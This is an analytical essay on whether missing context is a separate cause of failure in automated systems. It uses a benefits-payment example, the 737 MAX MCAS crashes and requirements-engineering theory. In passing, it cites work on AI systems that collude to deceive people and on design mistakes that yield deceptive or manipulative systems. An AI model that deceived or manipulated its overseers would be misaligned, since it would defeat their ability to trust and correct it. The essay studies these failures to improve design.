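# Whether Missing Context Is a Distinct Cause of Failure in Automated Systems

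## What does it mean for a system to fail from not knowing its context?

Many automated systems that pay benefits, place trades, rank posts or trim aircraft act on very little information. A program that pays an allowance may hold only a claimant's name, bank details and attendance record. When such a program does harm, the obvious explanations are a bad rule, a bug or tampering. But sometimes the program never received a fact that would have shown its action to be a mistake. It is not clear whether a missing fact is a separate cause of failure or a loose way of describing one of the other causes.

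In an invented case, simpler than real ones, a benefits office pays a man a weekly allowance on condition that he signs in every Monday. He misses two Mondays in a row, and the office's payment program stops the money without human approval, as it is authorized to do. The man was in hospital. The hospital recorded his admission in a health-service database, but the payment program never reads that database. He learns that the allowance has stopped when his rent payment bounces.

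One account of what went wrong is *context ignorance*, in which the system acts suitably given the information it has but lacks a fact about the situation that makes the action harmful. Two missed Mondays with no explanation look like an abandoned claim, and a clerk with the same information might have done the same.

A critic of the office could answer that the rule was bad from the start. This would be *objective misspecification*, in which the goal or rule that people gave the system differs from what its principals (the people on whose behalf it acts) want, so that it would act wrongly even with all the relevant facts. Suppose the office wanted to keep paying people who fell ill, but wrote a rule with no exception for illness. The program would then have stopped the payments even with the admission record in its files.

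A *software defect* occurs when the running program does not do what its specification says. The office may have planned for hospital stays by specifying a nightly import of admission records, but the import had been crashing for weeks. *Adversarial exploitation* occurs when someone deliberately arranges inputs or conditions so that the system acts to their advantage or to others' harm. For example, a former partner with a grudge might have used a stolen password to delete the man's sick note.

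The crashed import and the deleted note both leave the program without the fact about the hospital, just as the missing link between databases does. This overlap is the main reason it is hard to treat missing context as an alternative to the other causes.

Software engineers have terms for the different places where a fault can occur. A *requirement* states what should be true in the world once the system is in use, such as that people too ill to sign in keep their income. A *specification* states what the machine should do, in terms only of what it can sense and control, such as stopping the payment after two missed sign-ins. The office connects the two through a *domain assumption*, a statement about how the world behaves, which here would be that people who miss two Mondays have given up their claim. One can choose among the four explanations with a *repair test*, which means correcting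 one suspected cause, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the harm would still have occurred. Here, one could give the program the hospital record, change nothing else, and see whether the payment still stops.

### Authority and knowledge

The payment program is a *narrow-model system*, an automated system whose internal model covers only a few variables of the situation it acts in. A narrow model need not be dangerous by itself, since a thermostat works with only one variable. The program's narrow model led to a bounced rent payment because of the program's *action authority*, the range of actions a system may take without a person approving each one.

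Limiting what a system may do is different from limiting what it knows. Drexler (2019) makes this point in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report on how advanced AI might develop, under the heading "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". For example, a really good machine translation system would need to draw on knowledge of human motives, sport, technical subjects and much else, but it would still only take in text and return text. Designers can also limit what a system knows. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that published Drexler's work, described an earlier report of his as a way to constrain problem-solving systems by controlling which specialised knowledge they take in and keep.

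Drexler asked whether a system must know little to stay within bounds. The payment program raises the opposite worry, that a system may do too much for how little it knows. His "task focus" also differs somewhat from action authority. A program that only stops payments has a very narrow task, but it can still leave thousands of people unable to pay rent.

In one passage Drexler even treats ignorance as a safeguard. Because question-answering systems might collude to deceive people, he thinks it natural to give each one only the information relevant to its task, "typically omitting knowledge of general circumstances". This seems reasonable for his case, since the systems produce answers and he would have other systems, built as critics, pick out the bad ones. The payment program's output is an action, stopping a payment, rather than an answer for critics to assess.

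A system's narrow knowledge does little harm while somebody else supplies the missing facts. A clerk who had to approve each stop might remember that the man rang from the ward. A system that acts alone but has broad knowledge might find the admission record. A system with wide authority and narrow knowledge has neither chance to catch the mistake, because it lacks the fact and nobody is in a position to supply it. Broad knowledge does not guarantee good behaviour, however, and Drexler warns of enormous risks if autonomous corporations applied it to unconstrained profit maximization.

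A system does not have to be clever to fail from missing context. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that fairly limited systems can become hard to control once people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions. The paper is a conceptual analysis, however, so evidence that missing context causes disasters has to come from accidents.

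### The literal-minded machine

The strongest case that missing context is a distinct cause of failure comes from Dekker and Woods, who study accidents in complex systems, in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2024). They start from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. As they read him, Wiener warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) about literal-minded machines, which act on a model of the world but cannot tell whether the model still matches their surroundings. Such a machine works well while its model is accurate, but when the surroundings change, it keeps taking actions that would be right only if they hadn't.

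This is very nearly the definition of context ignorance, with the useful addition that the system cannot detect that information is missing. The payment program has no information about the hospital, and its records are the same whether a man has dropped his claim or is in a hospital bed, so processing those records more carefully would not help.

Somebody outside the machine therefore has to notice. Dekker and Woods attribute the difficulty of doing so to three properties of the automation. It is "strong" when people have delegated a lot of authority to it, "silent" when its supervisors can't readily see what it is doing or about to do, and difficult to direct when they can't easily stop it or make it do something else. A person monitoring such a system must step into a situation that is already going wrong, work out what the machine is doing, and then find out how to overrule it.

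Their bolder claim is that the mismatch itself is an inescapable risk for high-authority systems in the real world. They want developers to list this kind of misbehaviour as a top-level failure mode in risk analysis and testing, whereas current practice leaves each designer to deal with it case by case. If they are right, an engineer could remove every bug, get the objective right and lock out every attacker, and the machine would still one day act on a mistaken picture of its situation, because no finite model includes everything that might matter. Since this failure would remain after the other causes were fixed, missing context roughly meets the standard for a distinct cause.

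### The Boeing 737 MAX

Dekker and Woods rest the argument on one extended example. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had added software to this model called the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system (MCAS). When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

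The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors. MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides from flight to flight, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On the Lion Air flight, the active sensor read too high; Bellamy (2019), covering the Indonesian investigators' final report, describes it as improperly aligned. The aircraft was flying at a normal attitude, but the sensor data indicated that its nose was rising dangerously, and MCAS responded as its designers intended.

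MCAS also responded forcefully. Boeing's original design let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked the aircraft's handling near a low-speed stall, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the system activate at lower speeds. Dekker and Woods add that it moved the stabilizer faster than pilots could counter with their electric trim switches. It could switch off after ten seconds, but it came back on five seconds later and repeated this cycle while the sensor reading stayed in the trigger range.

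The Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and the training. After that crash, pilots received a procedure for cutting the electric trim and turning a wheel by hand. This did not work on the Ethiopian flight because the plane was diving too fast for the crew to turn the wheel against the air pressing on the tail. When they restored electric power to the trim, MCAS activated again.

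In one sense MCAS had a tiny range of actions, because it could do only one kind of thing. The example suggests that action authority has to include how hard and how often a system may act, as well as what it may do. Boeing had already fitted an earlier version of MCAS to the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation and with limited power, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick. The tanker's designers had therefore given their software more knowledge and less authority, and they could have done either without the other.

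Many people claimed that "the automation" on the 737 MAX had not failed. Dekker and Woods attribute this claim to how engineers defined the system's boundary. Boeing's engineers counted only the controller and its software as MCAS, and treated the sensors, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening as outside it. Under that definition the claim is defensible, because MCAS responded to a high sensor reading with a nose-down command. Dekker and Woods reply that Boeing had deployed all of these parts together, and that together they caused two aircraft to crash.

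I think the dispute about the line matters more for the definitions than they let on.

Whether the crash counts as a failure from missing context depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the controller, that diagnosis fits well. If it also includes the second sensor, it is odd to say the system lacked the fact, because that sensor could have exposed the false reading and Boeing had not connected it to the decision.

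The record also gives some support to the rival explanations. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another engineer wrote of faulty sensor data that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". MCAS did not shut down on either flight that crashed. This was a software defect if Boeing's specification called for a shutdown, but not if the engineer was just mistaken about the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also concludes that the dives violated Boeing's design requirements for MCAS, while Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations.

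Boeing also assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The Indonesian investigators, as summarised in GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, found that reliance on a single sensor had met all certification requirements because of incorrect assumptions like this one. That looks like a false domain assumption, and people lacked the relevant knowledge as much as the software did. Of the four causes, only adversarial exploitation is absent from these accounts.

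### A cause or a stage?

Dekker and Woods treat the gap between a system's model and the world as a result of earlier problems. They write that the danger can arise from many sources, and they name two. One is hidden interdependencies in software, which they connect with radiation and medication errors and with runaway financial trading. The other is bad input to a system with high authority, as on the 737 MAX. In both cases, an earlier problem makes the system's model diverge from the world, and the harmful action follows from that model.

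This makes missing context look like a stage that many failures pass through. A doctor who wrote "his heart stopped" on a death certificate would be right, but the family would still want to know whether infection or poison stopped it. Similarly, the payment program had no hospital record because the import crashed, and it stopped the money because the record was missing. The crash and the missing record are successive causes of the same failure, so there is no need to choose one as the real cause.

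Dekker and Woods could reasonably answer that a stage many failures share is a good place to put a safeguard. A second sensor would have dealt with this bad reading, but a supervisor who can see what the machine is doing and stop it may also be able to deal with the next mismatch, whatever its cause. This is why they criticize analysts who treat each accident as a basic design error with a direct engineering fix. The argument is persuasive about where to intervene, but it does not establish that the gap is a separate cause. A single pair of accidents, chosen because they fit the pattern, could not establish that either.

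Accident investigators can often avoid choosing between causes. The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the report's definition of a factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. By that standard, investigators could list both the misaligned sensor and the false information it gave MCAS without ranking them.

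Context ignorance is a separate cause from the other three only if a system can fail when its software works, its inputs are accurate, its principals would still endorse its rule, and a relevant fact lies outside its model. The 737 MAX does not clearly qualify, because a sensor gave a false reading. The case of the man in hospital comes closer, but only if the office would stand by its rule after hearing about him. It might well decide that the rule should always have allowed for illness.

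## Can the four causes be defined separately?

If the benefits office heard about the man in hospital, it might drop its rule, and then it would be hard to say whether the program lacked a fact or had a bad rule. The office would probably keep its requirement that ill people don't lose their income and drop only the specification, which is the rule itself. Separating the four causes requires distinguishing the requirement from the specification and recording why anyone thought the specification would meet the requirement.

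*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, sets out a framework for doing this. Requirements engineering means working out what a new software system should achieve. Zave describes the paper as showing that, for requirements, the environment is not just the most important thing but "the only thing".

### The machine and its environment

The framework first separates the machine from its environment. The *machine* is the computer and the program that developers will write for it. The *environment* is the part of the world that the machine will act on, and where people will see and judge its effects. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift, in which the controller is the machine and the environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers.

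Machine and environment affect each other only through *shared phenomena*, which are events and states that belong to both. The controller switching on the motor is a single event in which both take part. The state of a sensor in the shaft that comes on near the second floor is part of the environment and also a bit in the controller's memory. All other phenomena are *private* to one side. For example, a passenger getting tired of waiting and walking off is private to the environment, so the controller has no access to it.

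The framework then labels the engineers' three kinds of statement: R for the requirement, S for the specification, and K for domain knowledge, which describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. Because S mentions only shared phenomena, a programmer can build the machine from it without learning anything more about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson's paper, uses "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" interchangeably. "Assumption" is the safer word, because K contains the developers' beliefs, which can be wrong.

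Customers mostly care about private phenomena. A lift owner wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller in Jackson's example can detect only a sensor, not the car's position. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. These two facts about the sensor and the motor belong to K, and without them nobody could explain why the controller's behaviour satisfies the owner.

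The framework expresses this dependence as a condition:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce the statement on its right from the statements on its left. The condition means that if the environment behaves as K describes and the machine behaves as S prescribes, then the requirement R holds. Jackson stresses that the deduction must use no further knowledge of the environment. K must therefore include every fact about the world on which success depends.

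A second condition covers the inside of the machine, with P for the program and C for the computer that runs it:

P, C ⊢ S

If this program runs on a computer that works as described, the machine behaves as S prescribes. Together, the two conditions form one argument from the code to an effect in the world.

### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

The standard example concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and is very dangerous in the air. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, works through it and credits it to Jackson. The designers want reverse thrust to be available on the runway and nowhere else. The control software cannot sense "moving on the runway", but the wheels have sensors that give off pulses as they turn. This leads to four statements:

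- R: Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: Reverse thrust is available if and only if wheel pulses are on.
- K1: Wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- K2: The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

R follows from S, K1 and K2. K1 lets us replace "wheel pulses are on" in S with "the wheels are turning", and K2 lets us replace that with "the aircraft is moving on the runway", which gives R.

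Suppose water covers the runway and the wheels skim over it without turning. The aircraft is moving on the runway, so K2 is false. There are no pulses, so the controller keeps reverse thrust locked, as S prescribes. The program is correct, but the pilot still cannot brake with the engines. On the 737 MAX a sensor gave a false reading, but here the sensor is accurate, since the wheels aren't turning. This makes the example a better candidate for context ignorance than the MAX was.

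Easterbrook connects the example with Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt, an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* lists two deaths among the 70 people on board. According to the University of Bielefeld's account, the aircraft ran over an earth bank near the end of the runway and burned. The dead were the first officer and a passenger who was overcome by smoke and did not get out.

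The actual cause differed slightly from the one in the example. The aircraft touched down so lightly that its left landing-gear leg did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing. This delayed the reversers and the spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing. Easterbrook also mentions the light touchdown, although his K2 is about wheels. Saarland University's *The Software Horror Picture Show* also mentions heavy rain and a strong tailwind. The requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from a false assumption about turning wheels.

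The wheel-pulse story is therefore a teaching version of the accident, and it would be a mistake to cite it as what happened. But the real case has the same form. The designers assumed that a landed aircraft would press down on its landing gear, and this one did not press hard enough in time. The crew also lacked facts. They knew about windshear, a sudden change in the wind, near the start of the runway, but nobody had told them that the wind had changed direction or that the runway drained badly.

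### Where each cause fits

The two conditions limit where a fault can be. If K is true, the machine does what S prescribes, and R follows from K and S, then R must hold. So when R fails, at least one of those three claims is false. If R holds and the result is still not what people wanted, R was the wrong requirement.

A software defect is a failure of P, C ⊢ S. The program might ignore the wheel pulses, or unlock reverse thrust when they stop. A broken computer would also make P, C ⊢ S fail, although it would be odd to call that a software defect.

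Objective misspecification occurs when R is not what the principals want. An example would be a requirement, which nobody wanted, that reverse thrust be available during a steep descent. The definition also mentions the rule given to the system, so it covers an S that fails to deliver R even though R is what the principals want and the machine has all the facts it needs.

Context ignorance belongs with K, which can be incomplete or false. When K is incomplete, the derivation has a gap that a careful reader could find by reading alone. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), gives the example of traffic lights that never show green to two crossing roads at once. To conclude that crossing cars never collide, one must also assume that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work.

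A derivation can be valid even when K is false. The benefits office assumed that anyone who misses two Mondays has given up the claim. This implies that nobody who is in hospital and still wants the money ever misses two Mondays. The inference is valid, so the office would have had to ask about actual claimants to discover the problem.

### Where an adversary fits

No letter stands for adversarial exploitation. Easterbrook describes a building that only authorized people should be able to enter. A door lock cannot detect whether someone is authorized, so its specification requires it to open when someone enters a valid password. This keeps unauthorized people out only if authorized people keep their passwords secret. If a thief persuades a clerk to reveal a password, the lock still meets its specification when it opens for the thief, but the assumption about secrecy is now false.

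The same assumption can fail without a thief. Easterbrook imagines the system in a care home, where residents share passwords because they can't remember them. The lock receives the same keystrokes in both buildings, but the cases differ in who made the assumption false and why. Similarly, a lift makes the same wasted journey whether someone presses the wrong button by accident or out of malice, and Easterbrook notes that people do both.

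One failure can therefore be both context ignorance and exploitation. The lock lacked the information that the person at the door was a thief, and the thief had arranged this.

Some adversaries exploit a defect or a bad requirement instead. A burglar might exploit a defect by entering an overlong password that crashes the program and unlocks the door. Someone who finds that the benefits rules let him claim twice may be exploiting a bad requirement, even though every record is accurate and every assumption is true. But when the machine itself works, attackers usually give it false information about its surroundings, because they can then change only the environment.

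Designers also have to decide how much malice to assume in the environment. Van Lamsweerde, whose main example is an automatic handbrake, asks whether the designers should consider a robber who releases it. If they leave the robber out, K contains the unwritten assumption that nobody will interfere with the brake. He also distinguishes assumptions about how people ought to behave, which he calls expectations, from assumptions about how things are. Keeping a password secret is an expectation. The machine cannot enforce it, so an organisation may have to write procedures and train its staff to follow them.

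### Three kinds of ignorance

Calling K false or incomplete leaves open who or what was ignorant. The designer may have believed something untrue, the machine may have had no way to detect a relevant fact, or the machine may have received that fact but had no rule that used it. These cases can look the same to the person harmed.

The handbrake example shows a designer's mistake. The controller should release the brake when the driver wants to set off. It cannot detect what the driver wants, but it can detect engine speed. Drivers press the accelerator to set off, which raises the engine speed, so the designer has the controller release the brake when engine speed rises. But the air conditioning also raises engine speed when it starts, so the controller could release the brake when the driver only wanted to cool down. The sensors are accurate, the program meets its specification, and the designer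 would still endorse the original aim. A designer who had known about this effect could have asked for a button instead.

Jackson gives a case in which the designer's knowledge would not help. Suppose a lift owner wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The controller can detect pressed buttons, but in an ordinary lift it cannot identify who pressed them or who got out. The designer may understand this fully and still be unable to write a specification that works. Jackson puts this problem outside software development because somebody has to change the environment, for instance by adding equipment that identifies passengers. The payment program had the same problem as long as nobody connected it to the hospital's database.

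Suppose a scan of the man's sick note was in the payment program's files, but no rule referred to sick notes. The cause would then be a misspecified rule, because giving the program the same information again would change nothing, though people would still say that "the system didn't know".

The kind of ignorance in the 737 MAX case also depends on where the disputed boundary of the automation lies. The MCAS software alone had no access to the second sensor's reading, while the aircraft as a whole had both readings but no rule for comparing them.

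A false assumption does not always mean the designer was ignorant. Easterbrook points out that developers sometimes adopt an assumption they know can fail because it keeps the design simple, and accept that this limits where people should use the system. A password lock may be reasonable for an office even if its makers know it would fail in a care home. If someone installs it in a care home, the ignorance may lie with the buyer, or with whoever failed to pass on the restriction.

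### What can be checked objectively

The causes also differ in how firmly anyone can establish them. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a solution against the stated problem, from *validation*, which checks the stated problem against the world. Easterbrook divides each into two questions. For verification, the questions are whether the program on its computer satisfies S, and whether S satisfies R if K holds. For validation, they are whether the developers found and understood all the relevant requirements, and whether they found and understood all the relevant facts about the domain.

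The check of P against S can be objective, meaning that its result does not depend on who performs it. A tester can turn the wheel pulses on and off and watch what the software does. If the specification is precise, a computer can run the check. The check may still be incomplete, because complex software can have more combinations of conditions than anyone could test. The step from S to R can be objective too, but only if somebody has written down R and K precisely. Easterbrook says that writing them down this way is hard and perhaps expensive, so people usually check this step by hand, if they check it at all.

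Jackson explains why the machine is much easier to check than the world around it. Engineers built the computer to behave like a formal system, with keyboards that leave no doubt about whether someone hit a particular key. Nobody has built the rest of the world this way. People can argue about whether one car "hit" another, and any general statement may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Easterbrook imagines mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel compartments and use the wheels for exercise during the flight. Designers could rule out the mice and still not know what other exceptions they had missed.

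An error can go unnoticed when even a single word is unclear. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. A test could have confirmed that it tracked the current perfectly. According to Jackson, the mistake was easy to make because nobody had stated clearly what "valve shut" referred to.

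Easterbrook concludes that validation is always subjective. This seems right for R, because people can know all the facts about the man in hospital and still disagree about whether he should get paid. It seems too strong for K, because whether an aircraft's wheels were turning at a given moment is a matter of fact, which investigators may be able to settle after an accident. Deciding beforehand which facts will matter, and whether the list is complete, is open-ended.

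The parts that are hard to check may also contain most of the faults. The University of Waterloo's *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* attributes 50 to 60 percent of software defects to the requirements phase and only 10 to 20 percent to implementation. The paper uses "defect" more broadly than this report does. Its figures count defects rather than harms and don't separate wrong wishes from wrong beliefs about the world, so they cannot show how common context ignorance is. They suggest that a system can pass every test of its code and still have most of its faults.

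### Where the definitions give way

When a specification fails to deliver what people want, the framework does not always show which statement is at fault. Godfrey and colleagues list three ways to repair a failed derivation: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. More than one of these may work, so a successful repair does not show that the statement it changed was at fault. In the reverse thrust case, designers could add another signal that the aircraft has landed, the airport could drain its runways so well that wheels always turn, or everyone could accept that reverse thrust will sometimes stay locked on a flooded runway.

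The wording of R can also change where the fault lies. Easterbrook's version allows reverse thrust "only when" the aircraft is moving on the runway. Read strictly, this forbids reverse thrust in the air but does not require it on the ground. A controller that kept it locked at Warsaw would have satisfied that requirement, and the fault would lie in R for leaving out what the pilot needed. With "if and only if", which Godfrey and colleagues use, the same behaviour violates R and the fault lies in K.

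Many organisations never write K down, so investigators have to reconstruct it. For the payment program, they could equally well write that the office falsely assumed absent claimants had given up, or that it wanted to stop paying them and later regretted it. Some critics would go further and call every case of missing context a misspecification. The framework is open to this objection because it can sort failures only after someone has decided what the office wanted and what it believed.

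Some authors don't distinguish between requirements and specifications. Easterbrook gives as examples Suzanne and James Robertson, who wrote a textbook on requirements, and an industrial standard from 1998. On this view, the requirements are whatever the specification contains. An engineer who works this way can still find a defect by comparing the program with the specification. But if the specification says to stop payments after two missed sign-ins, it has no separate place for the wish that ill people keep their income, so the engineer can't tell from it that the instruction conflicts with that wish.

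Researchers also disagree about how cleanly a specification can divide responsibility. As *Engineering and Software Engineering* recounts, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1989 that a formal specification could and should separate software from the world it serves, so that a programmer would answer only for meeting the specification. The paper rejects this and calls software and the world inseparable. Its example is radiotherapy, where developers have to consider how staff position patients and whether they ever confuse one patient with another. Dijkstra's proposal would make defects very easy to define, but someone would still have to find out how staff position and identify patients.

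### When the specification is learned

All of this assumes that somebody wrote S. In machine learning, developers instead supply examples and a formula that scores the program's outputs, and a training process adjusts the program until it scores well. Godfrey and colleagues note that S then becomes informal, as K and R already were.

Suppose the benefits office trains a program on old cases to predict which claimants have given up, and lets it stop their payments. There is then no precise specification between the requirement and the program against which to check the program's behaviour. Engineers can use the scoring formula and the examples to check whether the training code computed the score correctly, but these don't settle what the trained program should do about a man in hospital whose case resembles none of the examples. The sentence "stop payments only on abandoned claims" is really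 a requirement, because the program cannot directly observe whether someone has abandoned a claim.

The assumptions also become harder to find. If the clerks who labelled the old cases never learned who had been in hospital, they will have marked some ill people as having given up. The program learns to treat similar people the same way, although nobody wrote down the assumption that absent claimants have given up. Given the same training data, one could say that the developers falsely assumed the labels were accurate, which puts the fault in K, or that they trained the program to agree with clerks when they wanted it to be right about claimants, which makes the objective wrong.

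Developers may also specify a learned system's performance as a rate. If the office accepts a program that is right in 99 cases out of 100, a single wrongful stop does not violate the specification. The office could establish a defect only by counting errors over many cases, so the man in hospital could not prove one from his case alone.

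## Is missing context just misspecification under another name?

A critic of the benefits office would say its rule was bad from the start because it had no exception for illness. A complete objective would have covered every circumstance in which stopping payments would be wrong. On this account, the missing record only determined which claimant the flawed rule harmed.

The same argument works for any failure from missing context. Someone can always write an objective afterwards that covers the overlooked circumstance, and point out that the system had a different one. If that is enough to show misspecification, missing context isn't a separate cause.

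### Broad definitions of misspecification

Some AI researchers define "specification" so broadly that the argument succeeds by definition. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper on systems that act by producing text, uses the word for almost everything a designer provides. In reinforcement learning, for example, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the specification includes the training environment, the reward function and the learning algorithm. Misspecification is any mistake the designer makes in providing these things. Zave and Jackson use "specification" much more narrowly.

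Under the wide definition, a designer who fails to foresee a situation has misspecified what the system should do in it. Kenton and colleagues discuss this under *distributional shift*, a difference between the situations a system encounters in use and those in its training. In their example, someone asked GPT-3, an early large language model, "Which colourless green ideas sleep furiously?" and it answered as though the question made sense. A benefits program trained only on healthy claimants would have the same kind of gap.

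The definition also covers some software defects, since Kenton and colleagues list bugs among the possible flaws in a reward function. Of the four causes, only adversarial exploitation clearly falls outside it, because they treat malicious use as a separate problem.

This breadth suits a paper about how designers' mistakes could lead to deceptive or manipulative systems, but it doesn't show that the mistakes are alike. Kenton and colleagues go on to separate faulty data, faulty training methods and unforeseen situations, so they still distinguish a bad objective from an overlooked circumstance, but as different kinds of misspecification.

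### Incomplete contracts

Economics offers a better argument for the reduction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. The ideal would be a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. An agent under such a contract would always have reason to do what the principal wants.

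Nobody writes such contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties didn't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such gaps and argue that most also apply to reward functions.

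Several of these reasons could explain the gap in the benefits rule. The office may not have thought of hospital stays, or it may have judged that writing and testing an exception would cost too much. It may have had no way to verify an admission, in which case economists would call the circumstance *non-contractible*. Or it may have deliberately left hard cases to an appeals tribunal, expecting the tribunal to know more when they arose.

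Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to large language models, on the grounds that nobody can work through every possible output. If this is right, a gap in the objective can be unavoidable and still be a misspecification, so one can't defend the payment program by saying that no designer could have thought of everything.

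### A reward written for somewhere else

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the gap as a mismatch between two settings. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she trains a classifier to recognise them and writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the classifier has never seen. The classifier returns a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into the lava.

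Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a misspecified reward, because Alice intended a reward that penalised lava and wrote one that didn't. But the story also fits context ignorance, because Alice forgot that lava might exist and the robot could not tell that it was looking at lava.

Their experiments, on simulated maps of square cells, include versions that separate these two problems. In an easy version, the robot has an indicator that correctly identifies lava. It may still drive in, because Alice tested the reward without any lava present and so had no reason to set a sensible value for it. This is ordinary objective misspecification. In a harder version, the robot has no such indicator and can only classify terrain as dirt, grass or target. This robot has two faults, and either would be enough to destroy it. Fixing only one would not help, because the robot would still either mistake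 lava for grass or have a reward that ignores its lava detector.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants. The robot assumes that she probably chose a reward that works well in the setting she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward the robot would earn if it followed the written reward in Alice's training setting, β represents how good she is at writing rewards, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Since the training setting has no lava, V is the same whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. The robot therefore can't learn from the written reward how she feels about lava, and a cautious robot goes around it.

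In the tests, lava covered about 5 percent of each new map, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often a robot entered it. Robots that reasoned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no indicator for lava. All the methods did worse when the robot had to sort the terrain into known types before scoring it. But a robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

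The remedy makes it harder to treat missing context as just misspecification. The paper attributes the failure to the reward, but giving the robot information about where the reward came from prevented it. Alice did not correct her reward, and nobody added a lava detector. If new knowledge can repair a misspecified objective, one could equally attribute the failure to the robot's ignorance.

### What a complete objective leaves out

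A complete contract specifies what the agent should do in every state of the world, but not which state the world is in. Suppose the office writes a perfect objective, a table with a row for every circumstance, including one for continuing to pay people in hospital. The program still has a record of two missed Mondays and no record of an admission. It has to guess which row applies, and if most people who miss two Mondays have given up their claims, it will probably guess wrong about this man and stop his payments, even though the objective is complete.

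A defender of the reduction could reply that the table should list only what the program can detect. For each possible set of records there is a best action, given that some absent people are ill. Perhaps the program should write to the claimant before it stops the money. If the program didn't take the best action, its specification was wrong. If it did and the man still suffered, that was bad luck. Neither case seems to need a separate category for missing context.

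This version improves on the original argument and does reclassify some cases. If a cheap letter would have caught most hospital stays, and the office would have wanted it sent, then the rule was bad even for a program that knows very little. But in the cases left under "bad luck", the software works, the principals would endorse the rule given the records available, and a fact outside the records makes the action harmful. These are still cases of context ignorance under another name. "Luck" is also a misleading name if the office could have connected the program to the hospital's database or had a clerk approve each stop.

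### Rules with endless exceptions

Another reply to the reduction is that no finite rule can list every exception to itself. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* discusses the common-sense rule that people can use a rowboat to cross a river. The rule fails if the boat has no oars, if it leaks, or if a sea monster is in the way, and anyone can keep adding to the list.

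The qualification problem is related to the better-known *frame problem*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004), AI researchers use this term for the challenge of representing in logic what an action changes without also representing the many things it obviously leaves alone. For example, a program that stops a payment shouldn't need a separate statement that the claimant's date of birth stays the same. Philosophers took up a broader question, roughly how a reasoner can tell which facts matter to a decision without examining all of them.

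The technical version is "more-or-less solved", according to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. McCarthy's own approach to exceptions was to have a program assume that the only objects with some property are the ones it can show to have it. If the program can't show that anything is wrong with the boat, it concludes that nothing is, and it withdraws that conclusion if somebody reports a leak. This deals with the endless list of possible exceptions, but somebody still has to report the leak. The payment program makes the same assumption when it treats a claimant with no recorded excuse as having none.

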